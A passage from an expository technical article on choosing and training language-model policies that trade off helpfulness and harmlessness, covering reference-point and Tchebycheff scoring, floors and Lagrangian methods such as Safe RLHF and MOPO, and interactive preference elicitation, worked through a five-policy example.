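
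The chosen policy is on the Pareto front wherever the targets are set. If another policy dominated it, that policy's surplus would be at least as large on every objective and larger on at least one. Its minimum surplus would then be no lower and its total surplus would be higher, so it would have been chosen instead.

This argument depends on the small term. Suppose the pool also contained a policy at (0.65, 0.65), which C dominates. With targets of (1.00, 1.00), both have a smallest surplus of −0.35, so the minimum alone can't separate them. The surpluses sum to −0.67 for C and −0.70 for the other policy, so C wins when the small term is included. Wierzbicki says such ties occur often in practice.

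The small term also limits the exchange rate. Suppose an alternative would gain g on one objective and lose l on another. Switching to it lowers the smallest surplus by at most l and changes the sum by g − l. If the chosen policy is really the best, then −l + ε · (g − l) can't be positive, which means

g / l ≤ 1 + 1/ε

With ε = 0.01 the limit is 101, which excludes almost nothing. A developer who sets targets of (1.00, 0.00) will get A, because A meets them exactly. With ε = 0.5 the limit is 3, the same as L = 3 in the first example. B then scores −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10 against A's zero, so the developer gets B even with these lopsided targets. Targets alone therefore don't rule out an extreme tradeoff, but a larger ε can. Any policy whose exchange rates stay below the limit can still be selected, because it ranks first when the targets are set at its own scores.

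### Tchebycheff scoring

Tchebycheff scoring (also spelled Chebyshev) is closely related. It picks the policy with the smallest value of

max wᵢ · (zᵢ − yᵢ)

where zᵢ is the ideal value of objective i. This is the achievement function with the targets fixed at the ideal point and the small term left out. The developer steers by changing the weights instead of the targets. The table compares the weights on helpfulness that select each policy:

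| Policy | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Above 0.833 | Above 0.909 |
| B | 0.467 to 0.833 | 0.610 to 0.909 |
| C | Never | 0.412 to 0.610 |
| D | 0.231 to 0.467 | 0.130 to 0.412 |
| E | Below 0.231 | Below 0.130 |

Every policy now has a range of weights, and A and E together cover 22% of the weights, down from 40%. Without the small term, however, the method can return a dominated policy, and Wierzbicki advises using this version "with extreme care, if at all".

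Tchebycheff scoring also stops choosing C if the developer allows random mixtures of policies and cares only about average scores. With equal weights, it chooses B 47% of the time and D the rest, which averages 0.69 on both objectives. This mixture is the single best answer under Tchebycheff scoring, whereas under a weighted sum it can at best tie with B and D. A small change in the Tchebycheff weights also shifts the mixture only slightly, so the method gives the developer finer control even on a front without dents.

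### Satisficing and goal programming

The idea of deciding by levels goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In the 1950s, he argued that people rarely maximize anything and instead form aspirations from experience, look for an option that meets them, and stop when they find one. He called this *satisficing*.

Goal programming, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1961, formalizes satisficing. It picks the option with the smallest total deviation from the targets. An option that matches the targets exactly has zero deviation, so the method can pick it even if a better one exists. For example, if the developer sets targets of (0.60, 0.60), goal programming picks the sixth policy from the first section, which has exactly those scores, although C is better on both objectives.

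Setting targets that are out of reach doesn't always prevent this. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give an example with two costs to minimize. The efficient options lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the targets are 0 and 3. No option has a first cost of 0, so the first target can't be met. Goal programming selects (1, 3) because it hits the second target exactly and comes as close as possible to the first. But (1, 2) has the same first cost and a lower second cost.

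Ogryczak and Lahoda trace the fault to a mathematical sign, because goal programming never gives credit for beating a target, while the reference-point method does. In their example, many options with a first cost of 1 tie on the largest shortfall, and the sum of the differences then selects (1, 2).

Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, compares the method to an ideal organization in which a boss sets target levels and a staff prepares plans. If the levels are unachievable, the staff gets as close as it can. If they are just achievable, it meets them exactly. If they are easy, it exceeds them and decides how to divide the surplus. The boss keeps control in all three cases because changing the levels changes the plan.

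The staff's judgement matters more than this picture suggests. Wierzbicki acknowledges in an early working paper that the result depends on how the objectives are scaled, but calls this dependence technical. That is fair when the targets are close to the front. When they are far away, as (1.00, 1.00) is, the scaling determines how the shortfall is divided between the objectives. In the Tchebycheff table, the same ideal point can lead to any of the five policies, depending on the weights.

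Later versions use two levels per objective, which lets the decision maker set the scale too. The *reservation level* is what a policy should reach if at all possible, and the *aspiration level* is what would be good to reach. The method rescales each score linearly so that the reservation level becomes 0 and the aspiration level becomes 1. Suppose the levels are 0.40 and 0.80 for helpfulness, and 0.60 and 0.90 for harmlessness. C then scores 0.70 and 0.17, D scores 0.25 and 0.83, and the other three policies each fall below a reservation level. D wins because its lower score, 0.25, is higher than C's, 0.17. If the developer raises the reservation level for helpfulness to 0.50, D's lower score drops to 0 and C wins.

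### Floors

Floors are simpler. The developer sets a minimum for harmlessness and takes the most helpful policy that meets it. Among the five policies, a floor of 0.50 selects B, 0.60 selects C, 0.80 selects D and 0.90 selects E.

A floor has an advantage that weights, knees and targets all lack, which is that it survives any rescaling that keeps the policies in order. Squaring the harmlessness scores moved the knee from B to D, and it also moves the choice for targets of (1, 1) from C to D. A floor of 0.60 becomes 0.36 on the squared scale, and C is still the most helpful policy above it. (This applies to the policies' final scores. Squaring each response's score before averaging can change which policies pass.)

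But floors can produce extreme tradeoffs. If the harmlessness floor is 0.86, D misses it by 0.01 and the developer gets E, which is never useful. Targets of 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.86 for harmlessness would still lead to D. Floors also give no credit for harmlessness above the minimum. With a floor of 0.60, a policy with helpfulness of 0.69 and harmlessness of 0.60 would beat C, although it gives up 0.05 of harmlessness to gain 0.01 of helpfulness. So floors suit requirements that are true minimums, and a developer should still check the exchange rate around the policy that a floor selects.

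### Training with a multiplier

Developers can also build a floor into training. To maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at b or above, training maximizes

average of [helpfulness + λ · (harmlessness − b)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (b − current average harmlessness))

where η is a step size. While the policy misses the floor, λ rises and harmlessness counts for more. Once the policy is above the floor, λ falls again. Mathematicians call this a Lagrangian method. *Safe RLHF*, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early use in language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and used a multiplier to keep average harm below a limit.

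For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. A floor on an average is a way of finding the weights, so most of the earlier points about weighted sums still apply. Suppose training can choose freely among A to E, with a floor of 0.65 and no KL penalty. The best policy mixes B and D and averages (0.73, 0.65). But the weighted sum favors B when λ is below 1.14 and D when it is above, so training may swing back and forth between them as λ moves. Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that multiplier methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

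The KL penalty helps here because it makes the policy change gradually with λ. If all five responses are equally likely at the start and β = 0.1, λ settles at about 1.06 and the policy averages (0.71, 0.65).

The final value of λ shows the rate at which helpfulness would fall if the developer raised the floor slightly. With no KL penalty, a floor of 0.95 gives λ = 3.3, because the policy has to use E for two thirds of its responses. A developer who set L = 3 could take this as a warning that the floor is too high. Keeping λ between 1/3 and 3 keeps the weights in the range given earlier for L = 3.

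### MOPO

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a multiplier method that learns directly from comparisons. Instead of a reward, it uses the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one from the dataset. It maximizes this probability for a primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets a floor on it for each of the others.

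For given multipliers, the best policy again has an exact formula, which gives the factor by which each response's probability should change. MOPO trains the model to imitate the responses in the dataset, weighting each one by this factor.

Three additions deal with practical problems:

- The estimate for each secondary objective comes from limited data and may be too optimistic. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, calculated by shifting the data toward unfavorable responses by a limited amount.
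- The KL penalty compares the policy with a recent version of itself, which MOPO updates at regular intervals. This lets the policy move further from where it started.
- Developers rarely know which floors are reachable. MOPO resets each floor at intervals to a fixed fraction of the level that a recent version of the policy reached.

With the last addition, the floor limits how fast an objective can fall but no longer guarantees a level that the developer chose. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy drops to its floor each time, five resets could take a preference rate from 0.60 to 0.35. A developer with a firm minimum would have to keep the floor fixed.

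Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five open models. The table gives normalized rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over five runs. MODPO is the weighted-sum method described earlier, and PARM steers generation with one reward model that covers all the objectives.

| Starting model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
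| OpenChat 3.5 (7 billion) | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral v0.2 (7 billion) | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr beta (7 billion) | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO scores higher than MODPO on both objectives for every model, and higher than PARM for all but Mistral. The MODPO and PARM figures come from whichever weights gave the highest rewards, so a poor choice of weights doesn't explain their lower scores. But many of the gaps between MOPO and PARM are about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations of up to 0.06).

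The floors probably didn't cause these gains. MOPO's best policy for given multipliers also maximizes a weighted sum of preference rates, so floors can't reach parts of the front that weights would miss. The moving reference policy and the different training loss are more likely explanations. Isolating the effect of the floors would require running MOPO with the multipliers fixed at their final values, which the published comparison doesn't do.

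With three objectives on Zephyr, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humor and 0.17 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. PARM's lowest score equaled MOPO's and its scores were closer together, although Agnihotri and colleagues describe MOPO's tradeoff as the most balanced. Both were far more balanced than a model trained only for harmlessness, which scored 0.42 for harmlessness but −0.79 for helpfulness and −0.92 for humor.

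### Floors during generation

A developer can also apply a floor while the model writes, without any training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method called SITAlign, which takes its name from satisficing. For each token, SITAlign follows these steps:

1. The model proposes ten candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate and each objective, SITAlign estimates the reward that the finished response would get, by sampling ways to complete it.
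3. It calculates a multiplier for each floor from these estimates, using an approximation that needs no repeated search.
4. It raises the probability of candidates with a high estimated reward, with the multipliers as weights, and draws the next token.

The floor can differ between users or tasks because the model itself doesn't change. But the method takes a lot of computation, since two objectives require 20 estimates for every token.

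*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* bases its case for floors on a small experiment. The researchers had Zephyr-7B write 20 responses to each prompt in a set of safety prompts, then scored the responses with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmless. About 90% of the responses that scored −12 or more were harmless. The researchers conclude that a response only needs to reach such a threshold, and that raising its score further brings little benefit.

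MOD combines the objectives in a weighted sum during generation. SITAlign, with a floor on harmlessness, beat MOD on helpfulness by 22.3% in GPT-4's win-or-tie rate, but MOD scored higher on harmlessness. Different weights would also have made MOD more helpful. The two methods were set to different tradeoffs, so the comparison can't show that floors give better tradeoffs than weights.

A test with different floors is more informative. Raising the floor on harmlessness improved GPT-4's harmlessness ratings a little at first, while helpfulness fell. Raising it further reduced helpfulness with almost no gain in harmlessness, which is an extreme tradeoff. A developer could run such a test before choosing a floor to find out where to stop raising it.

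### Training data along a ray

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference point to choose training data. It scores every response in a dataset on each objective and takes the highest score on each as the ideal point. It then draws a ray from the ideal point toward worse scores. The ray's direction depends on the user's weights, so that scores fall less along it on the more important objective. With two normalized objectives, the weighted shortfalls are equal at every point on the ray, so Tchebycheff scoring treats these points as evenly balanced. With equal weights, the ray follows the diagonal, where both scores are the same, and C is the closest to it of policies A to E.

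Responses that no other response dominates are rare, so ParetoHqD collects them, removes them from the dataset, and repeats this until it has enough. It fine-tunes a model on the 100 collected responses nearest the ray. To reduce overfitting, it then has the new models answer 10,000 more prompts, picks 50 good answers near the ray, and fine-tunes again.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. They counted a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times.

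| Method | Collapsed responses (%) | Hypervolume | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted rewards | 35.4 | 0.378 | 2,273 |
| Rewarded soups | 31.3 | 0.361 | 924 |
| MODPO | 14.0 | 0.507 | 514 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 41.9 | 0.633 | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0 | 0.753 | 56 |

The first method and MODPO produced only five policies each, compared with eleven for the others, which puts them at a disadvantage on hypervolume.

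Nearly all of the drop in collapse that Gu and colleagues report came from using a small set of good responses, although they blame weighted sums for the high rate. When they trained on a much larger set ranked by weighted sum, 35.7% of the resulting responses collapsed. Only 6.7% collapsed when they used a weighted sum to select a set as small as the ray's and ran just the first round of training, compared with 6.1% for the ray.

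The ray helped spread the policies along the front. With weighted sums, the sets of responses selected for different weights overlapped and led to similar models, because responses with similar sums can make very different tradeoffs. Gu and colleagues also built a dataset with a dent in its front, and the weighted sum selected no responses from the dent. The earlier argument that mixing policies fills in any dent doesn't apply here, because the method picks individual responses, not averages. The ray can therefore select a response like C, which a weighted sum can't.

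### Nonlinear scores in reinforcement learning

Training a policy to maximize a minimum with reinforcement learning is harder than using the minimum to choose among finished policies. Apart from the small term, the score depends only on the worst objective, so training gets little signal from the others. In the earlier example with two parameters, the gradients were (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. If harmlessness is the worse objective, training steps along (−1, 1), and harmlessness gains 2 units for every 3 that helpfulness loses. Once helpfulness becomes the worse objective, training switches to stepping along (3, 0).

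Experiments have given mixed results. In Shah and Jeewa's second grid world, Tchebycheff scoring found fewer solutions than a weighted sum. Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine algorithms included a Tchebycheff and a Lagrangian method, and at least two of the four runs with these methods on Qwen2.5 models showed interference.

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that nonlinear scores still combine all the objectives into one training signal, which can lose information and make training unstable. They present this as background and don't directly test it in their main experiments. But they do show, on simulated robots and other control tasks, that weighted sums can perform much better with a different training procedure.

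D³PO modifies PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that clips each update so that the policy can't change too much at once. In tests with PPO, the objectives' gradients conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding up the weighted advantages before clipping canceled as much as 60% to 65% of the signal. D³PO clips the update for each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also rewards the policy for behaving differently under different weights. On a four-legged robot with two objectives, hypervolume rose to 2.88, from 1.17 for the best of the other methods. On a humanoid robot, it rose to 4.03, from 2.08. D³PO achieved these gains with ordinary linear weights, so some of the weaknesses that people attribute to weighted sums may come from the way they train with them. Nobody has shown the same gains for language models.

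### Setting the levels in practice

Tchebycheff scoring needs the ideal point, which a developer can only estimate during training, and an error in that estimate can change the result. Suppose the developer has not yet seen a harmlessness score above 0.80 and uses (1.00, 0.80) as the ideal point. The largest shortfall is then 0.30 for B and 0.32 for C, so B replaces C as the best choice. Targets that are meaningful on their own avoid this problem because they don't depend on what training has found so far.

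Reward scores rarely have a clear meaning on their own. Until someone has checked responses that score around −12 for harmlessness, that number is no clearer than a preference like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe", whose meaning Agnihotri and colleagues question. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports such a check, but only for one reward model and responses from one language model. Training against that reward model could produce responses that score above −12 without being harmless, so the developer should repeat the check on the trained language model.

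It can also be impossible to meet every floor at once. None of the five policies, nor any mixture of them, reaches 0.80 on both objectives. If both floors have multipliers, the multipliers keep rising and the KL penalty counts for less and less. Using the same numbers as targets gives C, with a smallest surplus of −0.15, so the developer can see how much to lower them. It therefore makes sense to use targets first, to find out what is possible, and to turn them into floors only where a minimum is essential. Choosing good levels usually takes several attempts.

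Measurement noise makes it harder to tell whether a policy meets its floor. With the standard error of 0.05 from the earlier example, policy C would fail a floor of 0.60 in about 16% of evaluations, even though its true score is 0.65. MOPO uses a pessimistic estimate to address the opposite risk, that a policy below the floor passes only because of noise. A pessimistic estimate would also make sense when choosing among finished policies.

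Most importantly, a floor on an average allows individual responses to fall below it. MOPO's length experiment kept the mean length within the required range, but individual responses could still have fallen outside it. In the example with β = 0.1 and a floor of 0.65 on average harmlessness, 43% of responses are like B, with a harmlessness of only 0.50.

The developer could instead require 95% of responses to score at least 0.65 on harmlessness. The same kind of multiplier can enforce this, because the share of passing responses is also an average. In the example, the policy then gives C 81% of the time and averages (0.67, 0.65), so average helpfulness drops by only 0.04. But the remaining failures are worse, because a pass-or-fail rule treats every failure alike and the policy fails where it gains the most helpfulness. The share of responses like A, which do anything anyone asks, rises from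 0.6% to 3.7%.

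## Can a decision maker steer the choice step by step?

Decision makers rarely set the right target levels the first time, because they don't yet know what is attainable. An *interactive method* alternates between showing the decision maker a policy and asking for a preference. Each answer helps determine the next policy, and the session ends when the decision maker is satisfied.

People can have trouble stating their preferences in advance, even when they care deeply about the outcome. A developer may ask for a model that answers every ordinary request and refuses every dangerous one, then find that no such model exists. A harmlessness score of 0.65 also means little to someone who has never used a model with that score.

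Operations researchers often divide a session into two phases. In the *learning phase*, the decision maker looks at very different policies to find out what is possible, and may change their mind about what matters. In the *decision phase*, they compare similar policies in the region they like best. Contradictory answers are normal in the learning phase, so a method that treats every early answer as binding can rule out the policy the person would eventually have chosen.

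### What the methods ask for

Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, traces interactive methods back to the early 1970s and notes that the early ones differ mainly in what information the decision maker provides. In the reference-point method, the decision maker revises the targets after each result. In STEM (1971), the decision maker sees a compromise and chooses which objectives can get somewhat worse so that the others can improve. In NIMBUS, the decision maker labels each objective as one to improve, improve up to some level, keep as it is, let fall to some limit, or let change freely.

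In a method by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), the decision maker states how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another at the current policy. The method adjusts the policy in the direction this exchange rate favors, and the decision maker then gives a new rate, since it may be different at the new policy. Zionts and Wallenius (1976) instead ask the decision maker to choose between options, and infer which weights in a weighted sum would explain the choices.

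The table gives one possible answer for each method when the current policy is C (0.68, 0.65):

| Method | Decision maker's answer | Next policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The new targets are 0.60 and 0.80 | D |
| STEM | Helpfulness may fall by up to 0.20 | D |
| NIMBUS | Improve helpfulness; harmlessness may fall to 0.45 | B |
| Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg | 0.10 of harmlessness is worth 0.08 of helpfulness | B |
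| Zionts and Wallenius | D is better than C | D |

With only two objectives, improving one always means giving up some of the other, so the labels in NIMBUS add little. They become more useful with three, when a developer can ask for more harmlessness, accept less helpfulness, and keep honesty unchanged.

### A session with targets

Suppose a developer starts with targets of (1.00, 1.00), and the achievement function returns C. Wanting more harmlessness, the developer tries (0.60, 0.80) and gets D (0.50, 0.85). D is not helpful enough, so the developer tries (0.75, 0.60) and gets C again. The developer now knows that moving from C to D raises harmlessness by 0.20 and lowers helpfulness by 0.18.

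If the developer stops here, they will miss B. Choosing C over D means giving up 1.1 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained. Moving from C to B would give up only 0.7 points for each point gained, so B is the better choice unless the developer values extra helpfulness much less at C than at D. A helpfulness target of 0.80 instead of 0.75 would have led the developer to B. It therefore helps to check the nearest policy on each side of the favorite before ending a session.

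### A session with comparisons

Comparisons need no numbers from the decision maker. Suppose the person's preferences follow a weighted sum with an unknown weight w on helpfulness. If they prefer D to B, then

0.50w + 0.85(1 − w) > 0.90w + 0.50(1 − w)

which means w < 0.467. If they also prefer D to E, then w > 0.231. D has the highest weighted sum everywhere between these two weights, so two of the ten possible comparisons are enough to find the person's favorite.

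This works so quickly because it assumes linear preferences. Someone who judges each policy by its weaker score would like C best, but neither question includes C. If asked about C, this person would prefer it to both B and D, and no weight fits both answers. These answers would show that something was wrong, but not whether the person had made a mistake or had nonlinear preferences.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, studied how many comparisons a method needs when preferences are linear. In their setting, a user picks the better of two policies if the difference in value is larger than some small ε, and otherwise can't tell them apart. The algorithm has four steps:

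1. Find the best policy for each single objective, and ask the user to compare these policies. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Add policies that make different tradeoffs, until their scores contain enough information to determine all the weights.
3. Use comparisons to estimate how much each added policy is worth to the user relative to the benchmark.
4. Solve the resulting equations for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

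The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives, and in proportion to log(1/ε). A logarithm appears when each question halves the remaining uncertainty. Suppose w is 0.40, so that E is worth 0.60 to the user and A is worth 0.40. The user prefers E to A, so E becomes the benchmark. The method could then compare A with a mixture that acts like E some of the time and otherwise scores zero on both objectives. If the user prefers A when the mixture acts like E half the time, but prefers the mixture when it does so three quarters of the time, then w is between 0.33 and 0.43. These three comparisons are enough to identify D.

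Such questions would be rather strange for language models because they concern extreme policies that nobody would deploy. The method also assumes a "do nothing" option that scores zero on every objective. Shao and colleagues suggest that for ChatGPT this could mean giving no answer, but an empty answer is perfectly harmless, so it would score like E on the scale used here. The proofs assume an idealized user, and the algorithm plans in a known environment instead of aligning a language model.

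### Steering during training

In the sessions so far, the policies already existed. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask for comparisons while policies are still training, so that less computation goes into parts of the front that the decision maker doesn't want. They begin by training a set of policies with evenly spaced weights and no questions at all. Asking from the start had not worked in preliminary experiments, which they attribute to early policies being so far from the front that they misled the decision maker. After that, each round works as follows:

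1. The decision maker compares two policies. The first few pairs are random. Later pairs favor policies that seem promising, or that the method knows little about.
2. The method updates its model of the decision maker's preferences.
3. It keeps the 80% of policies that it ranks highest. It fills the remaining places with copies of these, and gives the copies new weights that are closer to those of the favorites.
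4. All the policies train further.

The preference model is a Gaussian process, which gives each policy an estimated value u and a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that policies with similar scores have similar values. The probability that the decision maker prefers one policy to another is

P(π₁ preferred to π₂) = Φ( (u(π₁) − u(π₂)) / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, but here people compare whole policies instead of responses. Because u can have any smooth shape, the model can represent someone who likes C best. The policies themselves still train on weighted sums, though, so the method could learn that someone wants a policy like C and have no weight that produces it. Li and Guo point out that other ways of combining the objectives would fit into the same framework.

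The 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization* adds a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to run like a dog. It also compares the method with eight others on seven simulated control tasks and the design of a group of small power grids. None of these tasks involves a language model. The abstract describes the robot's behavior as matching human preferences but doesn't specify who made the preference comparisons, so this result is weak evidence about real users.

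With language models, the compute and time needed for new training would limit the number of rounds. MODPO needed 4 GPU hours per run on safety data. At that rate, ten rounds with one new model each would take 40 GPU hours, and the decision maker would have to wait for every model. Searching a pool of finished models and filling gaps by merging takes much less compute. A model that takes the weights as an input, such as MAESTRO's, can respond at once. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for animated characters and robots, letting users adjust the reward weights after training.

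### Asking in ordinary language

ParetoChat lets the decision maker type requests such as "find a solution between the last two". A language model turns each request into weights, targets, limits or an order of priority. An ordinary optimization program then finds a solution, and the language model explains the result and the settings it used. Ceyhan, of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, designed ParetoChat for business problems. The language model is only the interface, and ParetoChat has not been used to align a language model.

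Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference-point method on four kinds of problem. Three involved choosing items under a weight limit, with two, three or four objectives, and the other involved dividing elements into groups. No people took part in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the decision maker, and a hidden formula gave a value to each solution it saw. The formula was either a weighted sum or a nonlinear one that penalized large shortfalls from the ideal point more heavily. The table combines the four kinds of problem, with 30 runs on each:

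| Method | Solutions inspected (linear) | Best one found (of 120 runs) | Solutions inspected (nonlinear) | Best one found (of 120 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 14.3 | 42 | 16.5 | 38 |
| Reference point | 15.1 | 47 | 17.6 | 56 |
| ParetoChat | 5.7 | 41 | 6.1 | 29 |

ParetoChat needed far fewer solutions and did nearly as well as the others when preferences were linear, but it did clearly worse when they were not. Its misses were usually small, and on average the final choice fell short of the best one by at most 6.5% of the difference between the best and worst values on the front. Part of the gap came from stopping early. When Ceyhan told the simulated decision maker to continue for at least 15 rounds, the number of runs that found the best solution rose from 1 to 9 out of 30 with three objectives, and from 5 to 7 with four.

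These tests were probably easier than sessions with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro both made the requests and interpreted them. It could also look up the exact value of each solution, which a person can't do.

In a trial on past courier assignments, ParetoChat had a more basic difficulty: it didn't give an objective full priority when asked to. The user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, then asked twice more how far it could fall. ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8, then 0.8 again, then 0.9. It put delay strictly first only when the user named the technique for doing so. ParetoChat displays its settings, so the user could at least see what had gone wrong.

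A request may have no matching setting even when it is understood correctly. Someone who has seen B and D and asks for something in between would probably be happy with C, but no weighted sum returns it. ParetoChat can handle some of these requests by putting limits on the objectives, if the optimization program accepts limits, which the courier software didn't. ParetoChat also assumes that the objectives cover everything the user cares about. A developer who keeps rejecting models may be bothered by their tone, which nobody has scored.

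### Experiments with people

Researchers often use simulated decision makers because experiments with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) used both simulated decision makers and real people, and compared three kinds of question. In pairwise comparison, the person compares their favorite so far with one new option. In ranking, the person inserts each new option into an ordered list and can rearrange it. In clustering, the person picks a favorite and sorts the rest into good and bad.

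All three used a Gaussian process to choose the next option. Zintgraf and colleagues also gave it some comparisons without asking the decision maker, since anyone who wants more of every objective prefers the ideal point to any option, and any option to the nadir point. In simulations with five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices, and pairwise comparison did worst, particularly when the simulated answers were noisy.

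The user study collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home, and had one minute for each kind of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions, compared with 8 to 10 of the other kinds, but the final choices were of similar quality. More participants preferred ranking than either alternative, although they rated it as slightly more effort. However, they were most likely to feel that the program understood them when it used pairwise comparison.

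This study did not test whether an interactive method helps people discover their own preferences, which is the main reason to use one. Participants followed a written description of what they were supposed to want, which let the researchers score their choices.

A second test was closer to a real decision. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam each chose among 75 traffic-control settings, with 11 objectives for delays and queues. They arrived at the same setting when ranking options, after looking at 8 and 12 of them, but at different settings when comparing pairs, after looking at 22 and 20. Both preferred ranking. Two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable, and there was no correct answer to check against. But the procedure isn't specific to traffic, and a developer could easily rank a handful of candidate models.

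### Starting points

The choice may also depend on where a session begins. *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) describes *anchoring* as a well-documented bias in which the starting point of a decision often greatly affects its outcome. Ceyhan cites Korhonen and Wallenius, in whose experience the final choice can depend on the starting point and on the path through the alternatives. Sessions often end after a few rounds, perhaps because people are satisfied or tired, or because they feel losses more strongly than gains.

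The five policies show how sensitivity to losses could produce such a result. Suppose someone values helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but counts any loss relative to the current policy twice. Starting at A, they would move to B, because the 0.50 gain in harmlessness outweighs the 0.10 loss in helpfulness, which counts as 0.20. They would stay at B, because moving to D would gain 0.35 and lose 0.40, which counts as 0.80. Starting at E, they would move to D and stay there, and starting at C, they would not move.

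Such a person switches policies only if an alternative gains more than two units for each unit lost, which is equivalent to limiting the exchange rate to L = 2. An interactive session could therefore steer them away from extreme tradeoffs, but their choice among B, C and D would depend on which one they saw first. Repeating the session from a different starting policy would reveal that dependence.

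NAUTILUS instead avoids the problem by starting from a point that is bad on every objective, such as the nadir point, and improving all the objectives at each step. The decision maker never has to accept a loss, and chooses only the direction of the next gain. Starting from (0.00, 0.00), any step that improves both objectives rules out A and E. At (0.50, 0.50), the decision maker can still reach B, C or D, but at (0.55, 0.55) only C is left. The decision maker may not notice giving up B and D, so a developer would want to see which policies each step rules out.

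### Inconsistent answers and small samples

People also make mistakes. Suppose someone's true weight on helpfulness is 0.40, which makes D worth 0.71 to them and B worth 0.66. If their judgement of each policy's value varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, they will choose B over D about 24% of the time. A method that treats every answer as final would rule out weights below 0.467 and never return to D. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to 14% if the answers were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because people remember what they said.

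A Gaussian process handles errors better because it treats each answer as uncertain evidence that later answers can outweigh. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique et al., 2026) reports that its method learned efficient and fair policies even when simulated teachers gave shortsighted or disturbed answers. Real teachers' errors may be less regular.

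A decision maker who judges policies by reading a few responses from each can also misjudge them by chance. Suppose that 65% of C's responses to a set of risky prompts are safe, and 85% of D's are. Someone who reads ten responses from each model will see more safe ones from D only 79% of the time. Rare failures are even harder to notice. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred, someone who reads twenty responses has an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

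Shao and colleagues address part of this problem by summarizing a policy as a few weighted examples. With k objectives, at most k + 1 examples are enough to reproduce the policy's average scores exactly. In their example of a trip to the airport, one route takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The weights show the user how common each outcome is, which a few randomly chosen trips would not show.

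For a language model with two objectives, this would mean showing at most three responses. Together they match the policy's average scores, but may not match the spread. A policy that usually answers like B or D, and occasionally gives a response with exactly its average scores, could be represented by that one response alone. This makes no difference to someone with linear preferences, but it matters to someone who wants every response to be acceptable. It seems safer to show the measured scores from a large test, along with some typical responses and the worst ones found.

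### When several people have to agree

So far there has been one decision maker, but a company releasing a model may have a product team, a safety team and outside advisers. Comparing policies by majority vote can fail even if everyone answers consistently. Consider three people:

- One puts a weight of 0.60 on helpfulness, and ranks the policies B, C, D.
- One judges each policy by its weaker score and settles ties in favor of safety, and ranks them C, D, B.
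- One puts a weight of 0.43 on helpfulness, and ranks them D, B, C.

By two votes to one, this group prefers B to C, C to D, and D to B. If it starts with B and C and compares the winner with D, it ends up with D. If it starts with C and D, it ends up with B. Whichever policy enters last wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

Discussion doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy simulated groups deliberating about how to rank several options and found that early speakers can have more influence than later ones, even when everyone is fully rational. Asking people for their rankings separately before the discussion would at least record each view.

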